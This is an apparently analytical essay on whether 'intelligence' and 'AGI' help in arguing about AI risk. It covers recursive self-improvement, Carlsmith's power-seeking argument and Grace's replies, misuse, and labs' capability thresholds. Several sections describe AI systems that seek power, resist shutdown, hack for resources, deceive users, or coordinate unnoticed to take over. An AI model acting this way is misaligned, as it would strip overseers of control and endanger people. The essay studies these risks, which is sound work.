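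Once AI systems were good enough at research, the number of AI researchers could grow very quickly. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (the fragments of text that models produce) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. From these figures, Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million human researchers. They put the plausible range at 2 million to 200 million, assuming that expert AI researchers cost no more to run than today's models. But economists have tested the growth formula only in fields that improved by a few per cent a year, so nobody knows whether it holds for a sudden increase of this size.

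These papers also show that people use the same terms to mean different things. METR (2026) notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others require accelerating growth or full automation. Cunningham and colleagues avoid it as a technical term and write "self-sustaining acceleration" instead, an example of selective elimination. "Intelligence explosion" is also ambiguous. Chan and colleagues use it when AI compresses years of progress into months or less, but Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for abilities that become infinite in a finite time. A forecaster could therefore consistently expect an intelligence explosion in Chan's sense while ruling one out in Cunningham's.

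### One slow step

AI is unlikely to become equally good at every part of AI research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days of the work 100 times faster but leaves the other 10 days of work unchanged. The project now takes 10.9 days, about 9 times faster than before. Making the fast part 1,000 times faster would barely help, because the slow part would still take 10 days. Speeding up more of the work would help much more. If AI made 99 days of the work 100 times faster, the project would take just under 2 days.

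The feedback premise therefore requires some breadth, but only across the abilities that AI research uses. Models are already uneven across these abilities. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but do poorly at complex debugging. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If choosing which experiments to run also stays difficult for AI, a laboratory could run millions of excellent AI programmers and still be limited by how quickly a few people can decide what to work on.

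Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. The strength of the bottlenecks can vary, because researchers can change how they work. A team that is short of human judgement but has enough computing power might test a hundred ideas instead of picking the best one.

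Unevenness could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. For example, running a model might involve two equally expensive processes, only one of which AI can improve. Progress may look explosive while that process becomes ten or a hundred times cheaper, but the total cost can never fall by more than half. An early acceleration is therefore weak evidence that the acceleration will last.

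Experiments also need chips, which take years to design and manufacture. If bigger models require proportionally bigger experiments, a shortage of computing power could prevent a software explosion. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on whether experiments must grow with models, because researchers can sometimes predict how a method will work in a large model by testing it in very small ones.

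Some steps take time however clever the researcher is, such as training a leading model, which can take three months or more. Ord calls the time one trip round the loop takes the "generation time", and proves that progress can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. He thinks this very unlikely. He finds it more plausible that growth accelerates while AI takes over from people, continues at a fast but steady rate once the generation time stops shrinking, and eventually levels off.

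A dangerous acceleration is still possible. A ninefold overall speed-up would be enormous, even if it fell far short of the hundredfold speed-up in most of the work. METR concludes that an acceleration might fizzle out for several reasons, but that there isn't overwhelming evidence for any of them.

### From AI research to persuasion, strategy and biology

Even if the feedback premise is true and AI becomes superhuman at AI research, it might still be mediocre at other things. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by dividing AI's abilities into narrow ones, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which produce most of AI's economic value. Only the narrow abilities are part of the feedback loop, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while the broad abilities grew at an ordinary pace.

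Ord gives a reason this might happen, which resembles Toner's point about training on answers that are easy to check. Even a model with unlimited computing power might fail to improve at tasks where nobody can reliably score answers. An infinite score on METR's time horizon, for example, would show perfect reliability at the kinds of tasks in the test, but not creativity or the ability to keep learning.

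Strong correlations between models' benchmark scores are limited evidence for transfer, because they come mostly from models trained on similar text by laboratories that wanted them to do well at many things. Those correlations might not hold for a system that redesigned itself to be better at AI research. It is more useful to ask what each ability shares with AI research and what else it needs.

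Hacking is probably the ability closest to AI research. It uses programming and debugging, and a computer can check immediately whether an attack worked. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect that a narrow acceleration could extend to mathematics and much of coding. A laboratory that automated AI research would find it hard to avoid also producing a system that is good at hacking.

Biology requires the same reading, statistics and planning as AI research, but experiments on living cells take as long as the cells need to grow. Chan and colleagues expect progress in biology to depend more on slow, noisy or expensive feedback from the real world. A superhuman AI researcher might design much better experiments and so need fewer. But it couldn't work out every result in advance unless existing data already contained the answers.

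Persuasion depends on knowledge of people. A model can learn much of this from text, and a company whose chatbot has millions of users can observe how they respond. But it is hard to tell whether a conversation changed someone's mind permanently, and a method that works on most users might fail on a suspicious general.

Strategy may be the hardest ability to learn this way, because wars and elections are rare, each one is different, and opponents adapt. A system could practise millions of times in simulations, but it would learn to win real conflicts only to the extent that the simulations resembled them.

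Transfer can also happen indirectly. Chalmers notes that better designers may be better at creating happy systems even if they are not happier themselves. Similarly, an AI that does AI research but has no gift for persuasion could build a second system that is persuasive. AI research differs from an ability such as chess because it produces systems with abilities of their own.

The indirect route makes the transfer premise much more plausible, but it adds conditions. Someone, or the AI itself, has to want the second system, and there must be data to train it and a way to measure its success. Superhuman research would help most if the second system required a better method, such as a way to learn from fewer examples, and least if it required an observation that nobody had made. Building the system would also take time, and people might notice the work before it was finished.

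Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. This delay would help with dangers that require many abilities at once, but not with a danger that a single early ability poses on its own.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Good and Chalmers both assume that the explosion ends in superintelligence, but that term may also cover several things. Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

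Chalmers similarly separates an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion and points out that either could happen without the other. He credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with discussing a third possibility, a rapid increase in the number of AI researchers. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) also treats speed and intelligence separately.

The forms have different strengths and weaknesses. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for physical processes, so a week-long experiment would feel to it like 19 years. A million ordinary minds can search a million lines of code for flaws at once, but it wouldn't help to have them all negotiate with the same person, and they may not find an idea that is beyond each of them. A quality superintelligence might find that idea but be too expensive to run as more than one copy.

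The growth model mainly describes the first two forms. When *A* stands for the efficiency of AI software, a higher *A* means the same chips can run more AI researchers, or faster ones. Ord therefore says such models describe an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He adds that the models may underestimate what could happen, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. But the estimates of *r* don't show how much smarter those successors would be.

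Bostrom argued for treating the three forms alike because each could eventually develop the technology to create the others, so in the long run any of them could achieve whatever the others could. This resembles Chalmers's indirect route. But Bostrom recognised that the same reasoning applies to present-day humans if they can build a superintelligence. The argument therefore can't show that the three forms make up one natural kind, since it would put ordinary people in that kind too.

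The differences between the forms of superintelligence matter most before one form has had time to build another. If we learn that a laboratory has a collective superintelligence, we can infer that it will find many software flaws, but not that it will outwit a diplomat. In this respect, "superintelligence" is a good candidate for splitting into Bostrom's three terms: speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

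## Takeover and misuse arguments restated in terms of specific capabilities

People who warn about AI could avoid the ambiguity of "superintelligence" by naming the abilities that worry them. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, similarly suggests replacing "intelligence" with "capabilities" or "competence" when discussing catastrophic risk. She finds that "intelligence" often derails public discussion because some listeners connect it with consciousness and others dismiss any risk that depends on such a vague term. A machine could overpower people without being conscious or really understanding anything.

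Krakovna would keep the word "intelligence" for research into whether AI systems understand what they do, so her advice is a form of selective elimination. But she still assumes that many abilities come together when she argues that developers are on track to build "generally capable" systems, which would probably outcompete or overpower people. She accepts that planning, science, manipulation and deception can exist separately, but expects them to improve together as models grow.

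Few developers would deliberately build an AI that is good at deception, but an AI may learn to deceive while learning to do something else. A program that learns to win at chess may learn to feint, and a model that learns to please its users may learn to mislead them.

Häggström (2021) argues in *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument* that the concept of AGI also has the drawback of making the danger look remote. People imagine that engineers must give AI every part of human common sense before it can improve itself and become dangerous, so they find any silly mistake reassuring. For example, an AI camera meant to follow the ball at a football match followed a linesman's bald head instead. Häggström replies that "common sense" tends to mean whatever humans still do better than machines. Examples of machines without it will therefore exist until AGI arrives, so they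 can't show that AGI is far off.

He would ask instead which abilities an AI needs to seize power. It might not need common sense, because AI can already do smaller tasks without it. One program became superhuman at Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a maze, apparently without learning that a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, which every human player soon notices. The comparison with a takeover is only suggestive, because a program can restart a puzzle after a blunder, but a system that blundered while trying to seize power might alert the people it was trying to overpower.

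### Carlsmith's three properties

A few months earlier, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, had given a detailed argument that barely uses the word "intelligence". When he does use it, he means a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and he invites readers who dislike the word to substitute the list. His argument concerns AI systems with three properties:

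- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** those models are good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world.

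A thermostat has none of these capabilities. AlphaGo plans, but it has no strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off.

Carlsmith calls systems with all three properties "APS systems" and deliberately doesn't require them to be AGI or superintelligent. He complains that people sometimes use "AGI" to mean little more than "the big AI thing".

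### The six premises

His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
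| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great harm, such as more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Someone who put the third at 80% and agreed with the rest would get about 10%.

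These numbers are out of date. Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable when he published it, and in May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. In 2021 his example of a language model was GPT-3, and he wasn't sure whether a system like that planned at all. AI agents now carry out long software projects and prove famous theorems, so premise 1 looks much more likely than it did. Progress in AI doesn't settle the later premises, which depend more on how well developers control their systems and how people respond to failures.

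### Why a planner might seek power

Premises 3 and 4 rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reasons to pursue many of the same means. An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it survives, keeps that goal, thinks better, and has more resources and technology. Carlsmith therefore expects that if an APS system plans in pursuit of objectives its designers didn't intend, it will by default seek power they didn't intend in at least some circumstances.

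He illustrates the difference this makes with an AI that manages an electrical grid. Suppose a flaw in its objectives makes it send power only to town A during certain storms, leaving town B without power. That is harmful, but engineers can fix it. The system becomes much more dangerous if it hacks into other computers to improve its calculations, or resists when the engineers try to disconnect it.

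Some simple systems have already learnt to acquire resources. OpenAI trained teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, but they learnt to seize the blocks and ramps and lock them in place. This is weak evidence about more advanced systems, because it is unclear how much the agents were planning, and the researchers weren't trying to discourage them from taking control of objects.

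Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false. Training might produce a system that never considers seizing power, even when doing so would help. He suspects this would be hard to achieve, because the system would have to keep overlooking something it could recognise.

Critics also point out that many people show little interest in power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how hard power is to get. Few people try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If he is right, a system that seeks little power while power is hard to get may seek more once it has better abilities or more opportunities.

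*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) raises the more serious difficulty that "goal-directed" also has several meanings. Companies want systems that can pursue an objective without constant instructions, but the danger comes from systems that take any effective opportunity to advance their objective, including strange ones. A house-cleaning robot could work well by following a vast number of rules for different situations, without looking for new ways to keep the house clean. An AI that runs a supermarket chain might forecast sales and plan strategy but never consider manipulating everyone's brains to increase profits.

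Her objection resembles Müller and Cannon's complaint about "intelligence". Premise 2 is plausible if "planning" means the kind companies will pay for, but premises 3 and 4 may need the more relentless kind. Carlsmith anticipates this problem and warns that people could slip between weaker and stronger concepts of planning. To avoid this, anyone making the argument, even without the word "intelligence", would have to show that commercial pressure or training produces the stronger kind, or that the weaker kind is dangerous enough.

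### Whether generality comes back

Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability doesn't require generality. A system that was better than the best hackers and mediocre at everything else could meet it. But his argument requires breadth in two other places.

One such capability is strategic awareness. A system that understands what would happen if it resisted shutdown must know something about computers, its owners and how institutions respond to threats. This takes broad knowledge rather than broad skills, and language models can acquire much of that knowledge from text. For example, a model could explain how a government works but still be bad at manipulating one.

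The other is premise 5. Hacking could provide money and computing power, but permanently disempowering nearly everyone would probably take more. Carlsmith lists other routes to power, including social influence, human labour, new technology, and control of automated factories or weapons. Some can replace others. For example, a system that was bad at persuasion might pay people to do things for it. A takeover would therefore require enough of these abilities, but not all of them, and perhaps no particular one.

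Like the repaired orthogonality argument, this argument doesn't require general intelligence to be a single capacity. The more precise threshold Carlsmith favours is a level of automation at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. That still resembles some definitions of AGI, though it describes what machines can do collectively rather than what one system can do.

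### Whether several narrow systems would be enough

Carlsmith allows an APS system to consist of many smaller ones, so the abilities don't all have to be in one model. One model might plan, another find flaws in software, and a third write persuasive messages. He notes that a well-coordinated set of specialised systems could act as a fairly general agent.

But something would have to coordinate the systems, and it would need strategic awareness, access to the other systems, and a way to get them to cooperate without their owners noticing. Carlsmith suggests that specialisation could make AI safer, because a less capable system may be easier to keep from seeking power and would probably do less harm if it tried. A system that is excellent at one kind of research but bad at hacking, persuasion and military strategy could be about as useful for curing cancer as a more general one, and much less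 dangerous.

Grace adds that people can use specialised systems too. An AI agent that made pictures would be far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 with AI tools. If a hacking system is available as a tool, defenders can use it to find and fix flaws before an attacker finds them. AI agents may keep an advantage in fast-moving situations, where a person loses time by consulting a tool, but she expects the gap to be smaller for large, slow decisions.

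She also questions whether beating the best humans is the right standard. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day fetching water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, thanks mostly to what other people discovered and built. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann's help. So we shouldn't expect a system slightly better than the best scientist to invent a superweapon by itself.

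This is a good objection to arguments about one slightly superhuman system, but it is weaker against arguments about millions of copies working together. OpenAI's computing capacity might support that many if AI could do a researcher's job. Grace accepts that a large set of AI systems could make great progress, and guesses that AI will be better than people at coordinating and at learning from what humanity has written down.

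Finally, some tasks leave little room to improve on human performance. For example, forecasting the weather much further ahead may be impossible for any mind. Grace suggests that persuasion could be limited in a different way, because people might soon learn to resist much better advertisements. Carlsmith likewise notes that a hacking system has to overcome the defences of its own time. These limits differ between abilities and are easy to overlook when an argument refers only to "intelligence".

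### Misuse

Misuse requires much less of an AI system than takeover does. A terrorist or criminal already has a harmful goal and some idea of how to pursue it, so the misuse argument doesn't need instrumental convergence or the orthogonality thesis. The model only has to supply an ability the person lacks.

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* gives three examples. An expert could develop a new biological weapon with help from a model that is good only at biology. Criminals could use a specialised system to carry out damaging, large-scale cyberattacks, and people without expertise could get help building a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material. If AI's abilities stay uneven, the first society-wide disasters may come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere.

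Misuse does not require general intelligence, but generality can make it easier, especially for people with less expertise. An expert can interpret the output of a specialised biology program, while a beginner may need a model that explains things in ordinary language, answers unexpected questions and notices mistakes.

*Transformer* also accepts that the risk of losing control of AI, unlike the risk of misuse, depends on AGI. Carlsmith's argument suggests that loss of control does not require AGI, because people could lose control of AI that is still worse than they are at diagnosing illnesses or organising a conference.

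### The thresholds that companies use

The largest AI companies already divide risk in roughly this way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all set thresholds for particular abilities, rather than for "AGI", and describe the precautions for each. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks have become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

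| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Non-novel weapons production; novel weapons production | Biological and Chemical: High and Critical | CBRN uplift: a tracked level and level 1 (also covers radiological and nuclear weapons) |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Cybersecurity: High and Critical | Cyber uplift level 1 |
| Manipulation | No separate threshold | Handled outside the framework | Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) |
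| Faster AI research | Automated R&D in key domains | AI Self-improvement: High and Critical | ML R&D acceleration level 1; ML R&D automation level 1 |
| Loss of human control | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Under research, with no High or Critical level | Stealth and situational awareness (tracked level) |

The definitions are fairly concrete. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It meets the threshold for novel weapons if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement if it could make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and keep doing so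 for several months.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends on how much people rely on a system and what it can access, as well as its abilities. This fits Grace's point that power depends on more than intelligence, since a mediocre system that controls important infrastructure could do more damage than a brilliant one with no access to anything.

About four weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the new requirements.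 It didn't have to decide whether Astra was AGI, which people were still arguing about months later.

The threshold still left room for judgement. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had concluded only that it couldn't rule that level out, and it paused some but not all of the work on Astra.

### Dangers that nobody listed

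A list of dangerous capabilities covers only those that the people who wrote it thought of. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this limits the framework to specific, named, measurable dangers. A danger nobody knows how to measure could be just as serious.

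The companies' lists also differ, which suggests that none is complete. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025, while Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation. Even an ability that looks benign can do harm. *Transformer* reports that the extreme flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o may have played a significant role in several suicides.

If general intelligence is a natural kind, people can infer that a model that excels at a wide range of tasks may also be good at something dangerous that nobody has tested. The studies of benchmark scores support a modest version of this inference, mainly for tasks similar to the tested ones.

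A company can act on that inference without deciding what general intelligence is. Google DeepMind uses general benchmarks, among other evidence, to judge whether a new version of a model has improved enough to need another assessment for dangerous abilities. It also expects its risk assessments to examine abilities that matter for several dangers, such as reasoning and tool use. In an earlier version of its framework, OpenAI promised to keep looking for unknown categories of catastrophic risk. A large rise in general performance would be a good reason to search harder for such risks.

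### A short warning for the public

The claim that AI may become more intelligent than people, and that we may lose control of it, is easy to say and remember. Carlsmith's version has three definitions and six premises. Few people will read all of it, which makes it less useful as a warning.

Selective elimination lets us keep the short version. A politician can say that AI may become more intelligent than people without settling what intelligence is, just as a field guide can use "species" without choosing a definition. But Häggström's complaint is a reason to avoid "AGI" even here, because the term encourages people to wait for a machine that can do everything. The politician could instead say that AI may get better than people at hacking, science and persuasion, which is nearly as short and harder to dismiss.

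The short version also gives little guidance about what to do. Tighter checks on companies that sell DNA would help against biological weapons, while closer monitoring of AI systems inside laboratories would help against systems that sabotage the people overseeing them. Choosing between these policies requires a more specific argument.

### Abilities that arrive together

Separate thresholds can also hide how likely a system is to cross several of them at once. Suppose a takeover requires five abilities, and each has a 50% chance of reaching a dangerous level within ten years. If the abilities develop independently, the chance that all five reach that level is about 3% (0.5⁵). If they always reach it together, the chance is 50%. Assessing each ability separately can't distinguish these cases, because the five individual probabilities are the same in both.

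Takeover risk therefore depends heavily on whether abilities cluster, though the argument doesn't require them to share a cause. Clustering matters less for misuse, where one ability may be enough.

OpenAI's framework considers one combination of capabilities, skill at hacking and the ability to act for a long time without direction. A model with both might get around the company's safeguards and undermine its ability to track every other risk. Companies could examine other combinations in the same way, such as persuasion with strategic planning.

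Anthropic warns that automated AI research could make all the threats on its list "(and more)" develop very quickly, which is a reason to expect dangers to arrive together even without a shared capacity. A laboratory might then produce systems good at biology, hacking and persuasion within a few months of one another, even if skill in one didn't improve the others.

The term "general intelligence" can still be used for the hypothesis that dangerous abilities tend to rise together. People who use it this way should say which abilities they mean and how strongly they expect them to be linked. For example, hacking and AI research might turn out to be closely linked, while persuasion and biology are not.
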